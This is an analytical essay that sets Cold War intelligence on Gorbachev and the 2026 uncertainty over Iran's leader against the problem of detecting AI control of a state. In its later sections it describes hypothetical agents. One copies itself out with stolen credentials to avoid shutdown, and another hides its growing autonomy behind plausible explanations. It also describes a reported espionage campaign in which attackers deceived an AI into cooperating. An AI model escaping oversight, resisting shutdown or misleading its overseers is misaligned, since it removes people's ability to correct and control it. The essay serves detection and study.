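In June 1988 the Office of Soviet Analysis came close to predicting the unilateral military cuts that would change many minds. Its analysts had followed a debate in Moscow about "reasonable sufficiency", the idea that the country needed only enough forces for defense, and saw that even prominent military writers now accepted nuclear parity instead of superiority. They also knew that Gorbachev wanted factories to make more civilian machinery. Most of the evidence still pointed to flat or slowly growing military spending, but they saw "a good chance" that he would make unilateral cuts by the end of the decade.

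The joint estimates were more cautious. In November 1988 the agencies judged that Moscow had good reasons to negotiate over conventional forces but would prefer mutual reductions, to preserve its side's numerical advantage. They thought an agreement might take years or prove impossible. On 7 December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men without waiting for an agreement. He would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. The troop cut amounted to nearly a tenth of the Soviet Union's military personnel, who numbered about 5.2 million.

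In his preface to the CIA's *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer describes MacEachin's testimony to Congress late that year. MacEachin said the agency had never really studied whether political transformation might be building inside the Soviet Union. If it had, he said, it could not have published the result, because people "would have been calling for my head". He also said that if his analysts had predicted a cut of 500,000 men a week before Gorbachev announced it, others would have told them they were crazy. Yet six months earlier, his own office had said there was a good chance of unilateral cuts. The office could apparently publish the general possibility, but not a forecast of cuts as large as those Gorbachev announced.

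Military evidence also took time to change. In December 1988 the agencies reported that they could find no clear effect of Gorbachev's ideas on strategic nuclear forces. Weapons programmes run for many years, so even a real change of policy would not have shown up yet. Change appeared sooner in the ground forces. By February 1989 the agencies judged that these forces had stopped growing after 25 years of continuous growth, and were highly unlikely to start growing again before the end of the century.

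That same month the CIA's analysts wrote that Gorbachev's foreign policy had "changed radically from that of his predecessors". They still introduced this finding with a paragraph about a Leninist strategy for dividing enemies.

### Tactical or lasting

In an April 1989 estimate, US intelligence agencies expected that the United States could reach favourable agreements with Moscow over the next five to seven years. They still disagreed about what the changes in the Soviet Union meant for the longer term, and they put the disagreement in the main text instead of a footnote.

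Some analysts saw the new policies as largely a breathing space. They pointed to failed reforms and short-lived periods of détente, and thought Moscow might become combative again once its economy recovered. Others believed Gorbachev was rethinking the national interest and revising the doctrine of permanent conflict with capitalism. They cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and his tolerance of power-sharing in Eastern Europe as evidence.

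The two groups could therefore advise the same policy for years while holding opposite views of the Soviet Union. The first theory predicted hostility after a Soviet recovery, and because the recovery never came, the theory was never fully tested.

Advisers to the new American president, George Bush, had similar doubts. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, feared that a reformed Soviet Union might persuade the West to disarm while keeping its own military structure. He thought the United Nations speech had little military significance, and continuing Soviet aid to clients abroad made him more suspicious. In May 1989 Bush said that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship, because promises were never enough.

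In May 1988, US intelligence agencies predicted that Gorbachev would use force in Eastern Europe as a last resort to preserve party rule. He did not use it when communist governments fell across the region in autumn 1989, and by late that year Bush's team had concluded that he was sincere. Bush met him at Malta on 2 and 3 December and later wrote that the meeting had made him confident Gorbachev was trying to match his words with actions.

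Personal contact clearly mattered to Bush, while his agencies gave more weight to troops and weapons. But the meeting came after a year of visible military and political retreat, so it is hard to say how much it would have achieved alone. A foreign president would learn little from such a meeting about a state under rule by advice, because its leader could be entirely sincere.

### From reform to collapse

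By then the agencies had a different problem. They had begun by asking what Gorbachev wanted, and now had to judge whether he could control what he had started. The CIA collection contains these forecasts:

| Paper | Main judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, September 1989 | Crises would continue, and ethnic violence or secession would pose the gravest challenge | Republics increasingly demanded independence |
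| Joint estimate, November 1989 | Gorbachev could manage the turmoil without severe repression; the CIA dissented and saw a significant chance that he would lose control | He lost control within about two years |
| Joint estimate, November 1990 | Deterioration short of anarchy was likeliest over the next year; military intervention was less likely but possible | Soviet forces killed demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991, and hardliners attempted a coup in August |
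| CIA, April 1991 | Hardliners might attempt a coup, which would probably fail | The August coup failed |
| Joint estimate, mid-1991 | The Communist Party would probably lose power within five years | It lost power within about six months |
| Special estimate, September 1991 | The republics would most likely form a loose association over the next year; disintegration was the least likely outcome | The Soviet Union ceased to exist on 31 December 1991 |

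In November 1989, analysts looking at the same Soviet crisis based their forecasts on different factors. The majority relied on Gorbachev's record of surviving trouble and gathering power. John Helgerson, the CIA's head of analysis, dissented, arguing that neither the old political system nor the one replacing it could cope with newly mobilised popular demands and a worsening economy. His argument held up better, because Gorbachev's skill mattered less as the institutions under him weakened.

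Officials treated these warnings differently. In 1989 the CIA's pessimism led the White House to set up a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse. By one account, White House staff later dismissed the April 1991 paper, which predicted the coup, as biased towards Gorbachev's rival Boris Yeltsin. The agencies also kept underestimating how fast events would move. Fischer notes that forecasts that had seemed alarmist often proved too conservative within a year.

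### The charge of failure

After the Soviet Union broke up, critics accused the CIA of having missed its decline. The *New York Times* claimed in an October 1995 editorial that the agency had mistaken an economic wreck for an economic power. MacEachin considers Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan perhaps the most influential of these critics. Moynihan wrote the foreword to Nicholas Eberstadt's book *The Tyranny of Numbers*, which made similar criticisms. MacEachin replied with excerpts from 36 documents and complained that few people had checked what the CIA wrote. One exception he named was "The CIA Vindicated", an article by Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson in *The National Interest*.

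The CIA's critics and defenders were often arguing about different questions. The agency has a good defence against the charge that it overlooked the Soviet economy's decline. Its director gave Congress bleak public testimony every year from 1977 to 1980, forecasting that the decline would continue through most of the 1980s. In 1991 a group of outside economists reviewed the agency's work for the House intelligence committee and found it hard to believe that any reader of its annual public reports could think the Soviet economy was booming. They did find flaws in some of its methods, especially in how it compared the size of the Soviet economy with that of the American one, so critics could fairly say that it had measured Soviet output badly.

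The agencies recognised Gorbachev's domestic ambitions in 1987, while he was still developing them, but they had badly misjudged his foreign policy in 1986 and were slow to correct themselves. Garthoff finds that the CIA tended to wait for announcements or actions to confirm what it might have inferred earlier from Soviet writings. He attributes this partly to a fear of being too optimistic about a nuclear-armed rival. The agency also saw its job as finding threats more than opportunities, and Soviet military strength overshadowed everything else it studied.

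MacEachin claims only that his analysts expected economic failure to provoke a political confrontation eventually. He accepts that they did not forecast the Soviet break-up with the certainty that critics expected of them. From September 1989 their warnings were serious and often right. But in their 1987 estimate, the agencies had judged the regime secure, so readers would have had little reason to prepare for the regime's collapse.

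Garthoff wrote his history for a conference that the CIA co-sponsored, and Fischer and MacEachin both worked for the agency, so their favourable conclusions deserve some caution. The documents they quote are stronger evidence, particularly those that were public at the time.

### How long recognition took

According to Garthoff, the CIA clearly recognized Gorbachev's domestic aims in November 1987, two years and eight months after he took office, and his changed foreign policy in February 1989, almost four years after he took office. The White House took most of another year to recognize the change, and some analysts may never have changed their minds.

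Part of the delay was not the analysts' fault. The CIA estimate describes a leader with no master plan, whose ideas grew more radical as milder measures failed, so in 1985 there may have been no settled intention to discover. Four years is therefore an overestimate of how long the agencies took to notice a finished change, but a fair measure of how long they took to recognise that the Soviet Union had become a different kind of rival.

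Sceptics' opinions shifted only when Gorbachev went beyond speeches and gave up things that would be difficult to take back, such as the Soviet position in Afghanistan, half a million soldiers and control of Eastern Europe. These were costly signals, actions that a bluffing government would be unlikely to take. Predictions made in advance also helped, because they showed which theory had correctly predicted these actions.

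### A change that wanted to be noticed

Gorbachev wanted other governments to believe that his aims had changed. He announced his military cuts at the United Nations, admitted weapons inspectors and let Soviet television broadcast parliamentary debates live. He also travelled abroad to persuade other leaders in person. American agencies still took years to accept the change. A misaligned AI that had captured a state would want foreigners not to notice that the state's aims had changed.

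The comparison does not prove that recognising AI control would take longer. Gorbachev's publicity made some analysts suspect a trick, and a state that was not trying to persuade anyone would not provoke that suspicion. But such a state might not attract attention, whereas the analysts of the 1980s knew what question they were debating.

Sceptics in Western intelligence feared that Gorbachev's new behaviour hid old Soviet aims. An AI that controlled a state would more likely pursue new aims while the state behaved much as before. The caution that kept American analysts from trusting Gorbachev too soon could therefore mislead their successors. A service that assumed a rival's basic aims never changed would be especially easy to fool, since it would read an AI's military build-up as more of the usual hostility.

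Waiting for decisive actions would also be more dangerous with an AI than it was with Gorbachev. His most convincing acts made his country less able to threaten others, so the United States lost little by waiting for them. An AI might do nothing as revealing until it had consolidated control.

Analysts of the Soviet Union could also watch real political opposition. They knew that Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking figure, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, wanted slower reform. When Yeltsin lost his post as Moscow party chief in 1987, they interpreted it as a setback for Gorbachev's programme. Such disputes let them test whether decisions followed the balance of power among Soviet leaders. In a state that an AI might control, a public dispute would be evidence of human rule only if the winner changed what the state did.

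## Checking whether the named leader gives the orders

Foreign governments could see Gorbachev on television, meet him and follow his quarrels with colleagues. When a leader drops out of sight, they have three separate questions to answer:

- Is the leader alive?
- Does the leader communicate freely? That means choosing whom to contact, receiving information that nobody has filtered, and sending messages that nobody alters.
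- Do the leader's orders determine what the state does?

Whether a leader is alive, whether he speaks freely, and whether his orders are followed are separate questions. A living leader might be unconscious, imprisoned, or dependent on a few aides who decide which papers he sees. Generals might ignore a leader who speaks freely. Only the question about orders bears directly on the reversal test, but the other two are easier to investigate, and a negative answer to either can show that the leader would fail the test.

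All three questions have arisen about Iran since 28 February 2026. The people suspected of governing in the leader's name are officials and military commanders, and nobody claims that an AI rules the country, so the case is only an analogy. But it shows how much well-funded intelligence services can learn about who is in charge when they badly want to know.

### Iran's unseen leader

On 28 February American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and seriously wounded his son Mojtaba. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that fills the post, chose Mojtaba to succeed him. The supreme leader has authority over the armed forces, the courts and state broadcasting.

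Mojtaba Khamenei first responded publicly a few days later, in a written statement on Telegram. His father had always given an address at Nowruz, the Iranian new year, but on 20 March Mojtaba's channel carried only a written message and photographs. According to Axios' *The Mojtaba mystery* (2026), the CIA was trying to work out whether the photographs were recent. A senior Israeli official told Axios there was no evidence that Mojtaba was really giving the orders, and an American official said much the same.

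The two governments had some evidence that Khamenei was alive, because Iranian officials had tried and failed to arrange meetings with him. This was better evidence than a public statement, since the officials were probably not doing it for foreigners to see. However, it showed only that they believed he was alive. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, pointed out that there was also no evidence that Khamenei was not functioning.

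By May, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran's supreme leader was playing a critical role in war strategy and probably helping to direct negotiations with the United States, but their evidence had improved less than their confidence. Cohen, Bertrand and Sciutto reported for CNN in *Iran's injured supreme leader out of public view but still shaping strategy* that the agencies still had no visual confirmation of where he was. He used no electronic devices and dealt only with visitors and couriers. The agencies relied on what they could learn from people in contact with him, and some analysts wondered whether those people were inventing or exaggerating their access so they could invoke his authority. One source told CNN that he was fairly removed from decisions and only sporadically accessible. Another said there was no sign that he was giving regular orders, but no proof that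 he wasn't.

In early July Zimmt said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026) that Khamenei was very clearly making the strategic decisions. The article predicted that the CIA would study footage of his father's funeral for clues, as it had once studied Soviet parades. Khamenei did not appear at the main ceremonies or send even a written message, according to The Straits Times' *How the absence of Iran’s new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). At the start of August Israel Hayom (2026) reported that some people in the intelligence community thought he might be dead, with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, pretending he was alive. Two weeks later Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) reported that senior Israeli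 officials considered the rumours of his death premature.

On 8 August the semi-official Mehr news agency released a 12-second clip of Khamenei that it said had not been published before. He was sitting on a carpet, apparently unhurt, and talking to the men around him. Mehr gave no date or place. NDTV's *Iran Releases Undated Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei Amid Health Rumours* (2026) said the clip closely resembled one of him teaching religion that state television had posted in March. An Iranian source then told the Russian news agency TASS that the footage was filmed before his selection, according to Zvezda's *Опубликованное в Иране видео с Моджтабой Хаменеи оказалось старым* (2026). On 24 August Iranian media released more archive footage from before he took office.

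Accounts of meetings with Khamenei were no easier to assess. President Masoud Pezeshkian described a two-and-a-half-hour meeting in May. On 21 July he said that contact was "increasing day by day", but in early August he called it very difficult. State media then announced that the two had met in late July, and on 10 August Pezeshkian spoke of a seven-hour meeting. In September he told CBS that he had met Khamenei twice and that Khamenei was completely healthy.

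In October the Iranian diplomat Abdul Majid Hakeem Ilahi told an audience in India that his friends had met Khamenei and found him very healthy. He seemed to say that the seven-hour meeting had taken place the week before, but Pezeshkian had first described a seven-hour meeting two months earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Mojtaba Khamenei is healthy, attended father’s funeral', says Iranian diplomat*, he also said that Khamenei had attended the funeral after all and sometimes went out into the streets at night.

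On 22 November media linked to the Guards released a video that purported to show the March session at which the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei. Azarmehr, a commentator hostile to the Iranian government, listed its oddities in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (2026). Three senior clerics sat so still that they could have been photographs, and he wondered whether AI had generated the scene. He counted about 30 clerics, although officials said 59 had attended. The hall also appeared to be somewhere other than the mosque one member had named.

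Some of this may have innocent explanations. The clip came from a forthcoming documentary, according to Head Topics' *انتخاب مجتبی خامنهای به عنوان سومین رهبر جمهوری اسلامی*, and documentary editors cut and combine footage. More importantly, its only images of Khamenei came from archives. Even if all the footage of the session is genuine, the video is evidence of how the clerics chose him in March but doesn't show whether he was alive in November.

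Khamenei's office has continued to publish in his name, including a written message to the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, on 26 November. On 2 December an influential association of clerics in the holy city of Qom declared him a *marja*, a religious authority whose rulings believers may follow. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* noted that the declaration gave no new evidence about his circumstances. He had still not appeared in public, and no new photograph or audio recording of him had come out since the war began.

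### The security explanation

Iranian officials say that Khamenei stays hidden so that his enemies cannot kill him. They have good reason to worry, since his father died in the first strikes of the war and Israel has made clear that the son is at the top of its target list. A senior Iranian official told Reuters, in a report NDTV carried as *Unseen, Unheard*, that only a few officials saw him in person. The official said the government published no details because a leak could help the United States find him.

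His injuries may explain much of the rest. Ynet's *US intelligence believes Khamenei remains key figure in Iran's war strategy* relayed reports that burns to his face and lips made it hard for him to speak and that surgeons had operated on one hand. Someone with those injuries might not send a recording or a handwritten letter. But his head of protocol said in May that the injuries had been slight and that Khamenei was in complete health, in which case he could have recorded a message.

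The security explanation also fits poorly with some official claims. If Khamenei really walked through Tehran at night, releasing a photograph weeks later would put him in little more danger. The cleric Nasser Rafii said that Khamenei's brother-in-law had footage of him at the burials of his wife and father, but that the Supreme National Security Council had forbidden its release. Footage of the burials would reveal little about where he is hiding now, though it might expose his injuries, the people around him or how he travels.

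The named leader's absence from television is weak evidence about who governs, because he could be dead, disfigured, or healthy but afraid of assassins.

### Whether anyone obeys him

There is less evidence about Khamenei's orders than about his health. One Iranian official told Reuters that Iran's coherent decisions and unified foreign policy showed that the supreme leader was in charge. Coherent decisions don't show this, because a committee of generals or an AI could also produce them.

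Disobedience is more informative. Early in the war Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states for Iranian attacks, and the strikes resumed immediately, according to JNS's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s disappearance fuels uncertainty over who rules the Islamic Republic* (2026). Outsiders could see at once that the president did not command the missile forces. To test Khamenei's authority in the same way, they would need to find an order of his that the people around him disliked and see whether the state carried it out.

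The nearest known case is a preliminary agreement that Iran signed with the United States. Khamenei publicly expressed reservations but allowed it, citing assurances from his subordinates. His father also used to keep his distance from decisions that might backfire, so Khamenei could have been in full control and acting cautiously. He could equally have opposed the agreement but been unable to stop it. Officials might also have written the reservations themselves. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group argued in May that Iranian negotiators attributed views to Khamenei partly to protect themselves from criticism at home.

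Delays are another clue to who gives the orders. If Khamenei approves large decisions by courier, they should take days longer than the small ones that officials settle among themselves. American officials reported that the couriers caused major delays in the negotiations, according to News On AIR's *Iran’s supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly living in secrecy at undisclosed location* (2026). This is modest evidence that someone reached by courier has a say in decisions. But a divided leadership would also be slow, and could blame the couriers.

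Whether the named leader gives the orders may change over time. Ali Khamenei lacked authority when he took office in 1989 and built it up over decades with the Guards' help. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli military intelligence officer, told Perry that the son might do the same, or that Iran might become a military junta. An intelligence service could therefore judge correctly in March that the son was not giving the orders, and that judgment could be wrong by December.

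### How much each kind of proof is worth

A government can offer several kinds of proof that its leader is in charge. The grades below are judgements and assume that the forger has the resources of a state.

| Proof | How easy it is to forge in 2026 | What it would establish if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Very easy | The leader approved the words, if he saw them |
| Handwritten letter | Easy with samples of the leader's writing | The leader could write and think clearly at that time |
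| Photograph | Easy | The leader was alive on that date |
| Recorded video | Easy if short, harder if long and detailed | The leader was alive and, if speaking, able to talk |
| Second-hand account | Very easy, since it takes only a lie | The leader was alive and at least one person could reach him |
| Meeting with a foreigner who knows the leader | Hard | The leader was alive, alert and able to answer unexpected questions |

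None of these proofs would show that anyone obeys the leader. Most are also weak evidence that the leader is communicating freely, because a captive can write a letter or read a script to a camera.

Written statements are the weakest evidence that the named leader gives the orders. A former Iranian official told Perry that Khamenei could no longer write and that three senior officials had drafted a call for national unity issued in his name. Healthy leaders also use speechwriters, so ghostwriting alone does not mean that someone else rules. Handwritten statements are slightly better evidence when experts have genuine samples for comparison, but experts cannot examine the ink or paper of a copy released online.

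The date of a photograph or video can matter more than whether it is real. The clip of 8 August apparently showed the real Khamenei, so software that looks for signs of AI generation would have been right to pass it. Analysts needed something in the picture that could only date from after 28 February. The most obvious evidence would have been his injuries, but he appeared to have none. Old footage is easy to get and carries less risk than a fake, because even if someone recognises it, the man in it is still the leader. A careful forger could add a newspaper or a scar to make it look recent.

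Analysts also have to check who released an image, or they may blame a government for forging material that other people posted. In April an account on X posted a video of Khamenei walking into a military operations room and attributed it to Iran. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found no evidence that any official account had published it and saw signs that it was AI-generated. In August another user posted a clip and claimed it showed Khamenei in public during a visit by Pakistan's army chief. Soch Fact Check found that the footage was archival.

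The credibility of a second-hand account depends partly on the witness's interests. Pezeshkian gains standing by claiming long meetings with Khamenei, so his admission that contact was very difficult is more believable than his praise. Two witnesses from rival factions independently describing the same meeting would be more convincing than ten officials repeating one story. Rafii got his account of Khamenei's perfect health and 16-hour working days from the brother-in-law, so his audience heard it third-hand.

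Even people who meet the leader can be unsure whom they met. *Amid reports of health, new Mojtaba Khamenei's video surfaces* relays an unverified report by the broadcaster Iran International that Pezeshkian met Khamenei for a few minutes in a dark car. Pezeshkian reportedly could not see Khamenei's face or shake his hand, and was not certain that the voice was Khamenei's. Someone staging a false meeting would want similar conditions.

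A foreigner who already knew the leader would make the best witness, provided the meeting was long, well lit and unscripted. A double might be convincing at a distance but would struggle to answer questions about shared memories. There may be few such witnesses for Khamenei, because even before the war he seldom appeared in public and few Iranians had heard him speak.

### Andropov and Kim Jong Il

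Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, was last seen in public in August 1983. His kidneys were failing, and he spent most of his remaining months in hospital. When he missed the Red Square parade in November 1983, Soviet spokesmen said he had a cold. Statements continued to appear in his name until he died on 9 February 1984.

Andropov was gravely ill in December 1983, as some foreigners suspected, but the Central Committee promoted several officials he favoured at its meeting that month, which suggests that he still had influence. It is less certain that he controlled what the committee received in his name. His aide Arkady Volsky later said that Andropov had added a passage to his speech for the meeting, asking for Gorbachev to take charge in his absence, and that the passage was missing from the text members received. If Volsky was right, Andropov could still express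 his wishes, but his colleagues decided which of them the Central Committee would read.

Foreign governments can fail to notice even a dictator's death. North Korea said that Kim Jong Il died on 17 December 2011, and its state television announced the death two days later. South Korea's government learned of it from the broadcast. Nothing the North Korean state visibly did in those two days had alerted its neighbours.

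A two-day absence would not have worried anyone. Khamenei's absence has lasted nine months, and the Iranian state has kept fighting, negotiating and appointing officials throughout. Institutions in both countries could operate for a while without visible direction from the leader, so a state's normal functioning is weak evidence of who is in charge.

### When the leader is visible

The leader of a state under AI control might never disappear from public view. An AI ruling through a figurehead would do better with a healthy one who appeared often and met foreign visitors, since an absent leader attracts the attention of intelligence services. Iran's recycled clips are, if anything, a sign of human caution or clumsiness. An AI able to produce convincing video would have had little reason to leave its figurehead unseen for nine months, unless it feared that experts would detect the forgery.

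Khamenei's precautions would also make him harder for an AI to steer. A handwritten note carried by a courier does not pass through a computer where an AI could alter it, although an AI might have prepared the briefing that prompted the note. A president who reads every report on a screen and discusses it with an AI assistant is easier for foreign governments to observe, but also easier for an AI to steer.

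Proof of life cannot show whether an AI is ruling through the advice it gives a leader. Suppose a president gives live press conferences, travels abroad and telephones whomever she likes, and her ministries carry out her orders at once. A foreign government that checked only these things would conclude that she was in charge, even if a misaligned AI shaped every important order and she could no longer reject its advice. The government would learn more by finding out where her information comes from and whether she has ever overruled the AI.

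## Looking for traces of AI in a state's texts, networks and operations

An AI that ruled through a leader's briefings would have to read reports, write text and send instructions. Foreign intelligence services might detect some of this activity, so they could look for signs of the AI as well as study the leader. Their analysts would need indicators, which are observable events that are more likely under one explanation than another. Most traces of AI would be as consistent with ordinary delegation as with AI control, because many governments openly use AI while humans stay in charge.

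Bollinger and colleagues spent twelve weeks compiling a detailed list of possible traces for Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, using existing research and their own 14 interviews. The chapter on the computing that AI agents depend on draws on only four interviewees, and the chapter on how agents behave draws on three. The list is informed opinion and remains untested.

### The escaped agent and the official one

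Bollinger and colleagues describe two hypothetical AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One works in the research department of the company that built it. It recognises that a coming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown, and asks for extra computing power in requests that look routine. It then escapes by using stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers, and pays for more servers with cryptocurrency earned by reporting software flaws. Bollinger and colleagues judged that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities needed to do this, but that the gap was closing quickly.

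A ministry of defence installs the other agent to manage military supplies, so it never has to escape. The ministry gives it access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets. The agent begins rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and its purchases no longer match what commanders want. When officials ask about this, its explanations satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding alone. Over six months it becomes hard to override without disrupting operations. When fighting then starts, forward positions run short of supplies.

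The government could still override the supply system, though with some loss, so the system has not captured the state. It resembles an early stage of rule by advice, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect than the escaped agent. An escaped agent has to acquire computers and money, whereas the supply system has permission for everything it touches, so investigators would find no break-in. They would have to judge whether its decisions still matched what the ministry wanted, which foreigners seldom know. Bollinger and colleagues think open sources might reveal side effects such as odd purchases, but would be unlikely to reveal the problem directly.

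The safety engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that makes a similar distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. Active loss of control should leave more traces, because the AI has to do something its overseers would object to. In passive loss of control, the main change is that people no longer do the oversight they used to do.

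An official agent would become easier to detect if it started acquiring outside resources without permission, and Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching for this. An AI steering a whole government might never need to act without permission, because it could get ministers to approve the purchases.

### Twelve traces and their ratings

Bollinger and colleagues rate each trace on feasibility and detection value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with today's open-source methods, allowing for attempts to hide or imitate it. Detection value is how much the trace would reveal if found. The ratings concern AI agents in general, so the last column of the table adds a judgement about how useful each trace would be for detecting AI control of a rival government.

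| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use against a rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of bad AI behaviour that users post | High | High | Poor, since officials seldom post theirs |
| Outputs out of proportion to the task | High | High | Poor, since states often do more than a task needs |
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Good only if the models run outside the state's own data centres |
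| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Good with access to officials' private views |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with regulators' powers | High | Limited, since a state can authorise its own |
| Drift in procurement, budgets and filings | High | Medium | Good where the state publishes honest records |
| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium | Limited, since it mostly exposes carelessness |
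| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Poor, since someone has to file a report |
| Security and supply chains of AI vendors | Medium | Medium | Fair, since it may show what a ministry relies on |
| Statistical habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Fair, since it may link several agencies to one system |
| Unusual decision chains | Medium | Medium | Fair over a long period |
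| Activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low | Poor, since obedient AI is just as fast |

Most of the highly rated traces distinguish a machine from a person, or a disobedient machine from its user. A foreign service already expects a modern government to use machines, and it cannot ask the users what they wanted.

### Outputs out of proportion to the task

The three people interviewed about behaviour agreed that an agent's output is the best way to tell an autonomous AI from a human misusing one. Human attackers have limited time and patience, so they do the minimum. One interviewee gave the example of a human who disguises a single function in a program and renames a few variables, whereas an autonomous AI would disguise the entire program. Another warning sign is a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an extremely sophisticated attack on a trivial target with hardly any defences.

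Both tests are much weaker when the suspect is a government. Governments normally show state-level sophistication, and ministries produced needlessly long documents before they had computers. An obedient AI will also produce far more than a task needs if an official tells it to be thorough.

The subject of unrequested text may be more informative than its amount. Suppose that draft laws on transport, health and fisheries all contained clauses that no minister had requested, each making some AI system harder to switch off. A misaligned AI would have a reason to add them, but so would a software company lobbying to protect its contracts. Analysts would therefore need to check whether the clauses protected one vendor's revenue or the AI's continued operation.

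### Procurement and budget drift

To detect an AI's influence inside an institution, Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching whether contracts go to fewer and fewer suppliers, whether spending departs from the stated strategy, and whether successive contract amendments widen what an AI system may do. They would also look for results that do not match the institution's stated aims, and for officials who switch from calling their work "AI-assisted" to calling it "AI-driven". Procurement and budget records often go back decades, so analysts can compare current patterns with those from before the AI arrived.

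Corruption also concentrates contracts, and a war or a new finance minister can make a budget depart from the published strategy. In a closed or captured state, the records may be secret or false.

Contract amendments are probably the most useful of these records. If successive amendments gave one system the job of briefing ministers, drafting their orders and releasing payments, a foreign intelligence service would know where officials no longer had a human alternative to it, and so where capture was possible. The service could then send spies to find out whether anyone there still refused the system's recommendations.

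### Unusual decision chains

The interviewees saw almost no difference between an autonomous AI and one under human direction in a single step, such as getting past a firewall. They expected differences to show over a whole operation. Human attackers leave traces in criminal markets because they buy stolen passwords, share equipment and work with other groups, while an AI could do everything itself. One interviewee also expected the first rogue AIs to behave strangely, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data. He had seen an AI try to submit fabricated research to a public software project, which he thought no rational human attacker would do.

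Large decisions in human governments leave traces while they are being made. Ministries circulate drafts, lobbyists hear of the plan, and the losing side complains to journalists. If a state repeatedly made major changes without any of these traces, and its treasury, army and foreign ministry all changed position on the same day, analysts could reasonably ask what had coordinated them. One interviewee suggested that copies of the same model in different places might secretly cooperate, which would produce such simultaneous changes.

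A scarcity of drafts and leaks would be weak evidence of AI control on its own, because a dictator who plans with three trusted friends also leaves few. Analysts would therefore have to compare the state with its own past. The scarcity would be stronger evidence in a government that used to quarrel and leak, and stronger still if the change followed the arrival of a shared AI system rather than a purge or a new leader.

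It is hard to detect an AI-controlled state by looking for anything abnormal. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag strange computer behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that descriptions of known threats written by people had worked better. Nobody can write such a description for an AI-controlled state, because there are no known examples.

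### Pace, and the espionage campaign of 2025

An AI agent once worked on the code-sharing site GitHub for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. The people who told Bollinger and colleagues about this case expected later agents to keep office hours and even simulate lunch breaks. Attackers already randomise their software's timing to make it look human, and defenders try to detect this. An agent with no deadline might also work through a task step by step at an ordinary speed, without intending to deceive.

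Even a very fast operation may have a human behind it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched.

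The operators had chosen the targets, and they stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They got the AI to cooperate partly by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. A victim could have correctly inferred from the speed alone that a machine was attacking, but a government had still ordered the attack. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems without instructions to do so, and the company's staff could not have inferred from the speed alone that no human had chosen them as a target.

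Anthropic could see much more than the victims could because the AI ran on its service. It had both the operators' instructions and the AI's actions, so it could tell who had set the aim. But the account is the company's own, and Bollinger and colleagues advise analysts to treat AI companies as interested parties, since dramatic stories about what their systems can do may help them commercially.

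### Traffic to the companies that run AI models

According to a cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed, the most capable models need at least 8 to 16 specialised processors to run, and some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations own such equipment, so most AI agents do their reasoning on servers run by a small number of cloud companies. Each step sends a request to a known internet address, so someone watching the network can see that a computer contacted that address, and when, without being able to read the message.

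The interviewees trusted this method most, but so many programmers and businesses use AI services that only traffic of unusual volume or timing would stand out. Bollinger and colleagues associate the trace mainly with the escaped agent, which has no legitimate reason to send requests to these services. A ministry with a contract for an AI service is supposed to send them, and its traffic records would look much the same whether officials read the answers critically or approved all of them.

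When an organisation runs a model on its own machines, Bollinger and colleagues put the external traces "close to zero", because no outside company sends a bill, keeps logs or sees the requests. Their interviewees were not very worried about this, since models that fit on a computer costing less than $5,000 reason poorly. They also expected rising hardware prices to push users towards the big cloud companies.

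A government does not face the same constraint, because it can buy thousands of processors, install a model that anyone can download, or order a domestic company to supply a better one. Requests from the president's office would then travel over cables inside the country, perhaps on a network with no connection to the internet. To read them, a foreign intelligence service would have to tap that network or recruit someone who maintained it. It could still observe data-centre construction and power use from outside, but these would show only how much computing power the state had, not what the computers were deciding. The states most able to run advanced AI at home would therefore be the hardest to watch this way, and they may also be the states where AI control would be most dangerous.

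Smaller states may rely on foreign cloud companies for years. A provider's home government might then learn roughly how much a rival's ministries used AI, and the provider could interrupt the service. A misaligned AI in such a government would therefore have good reason to move to domestic machines. If it did, traffic abroad would fall while AI use at home stayed the same. But a human government that wanted to keep its secrets from foreign companies would do the same.

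### What users report about misbehaving AI

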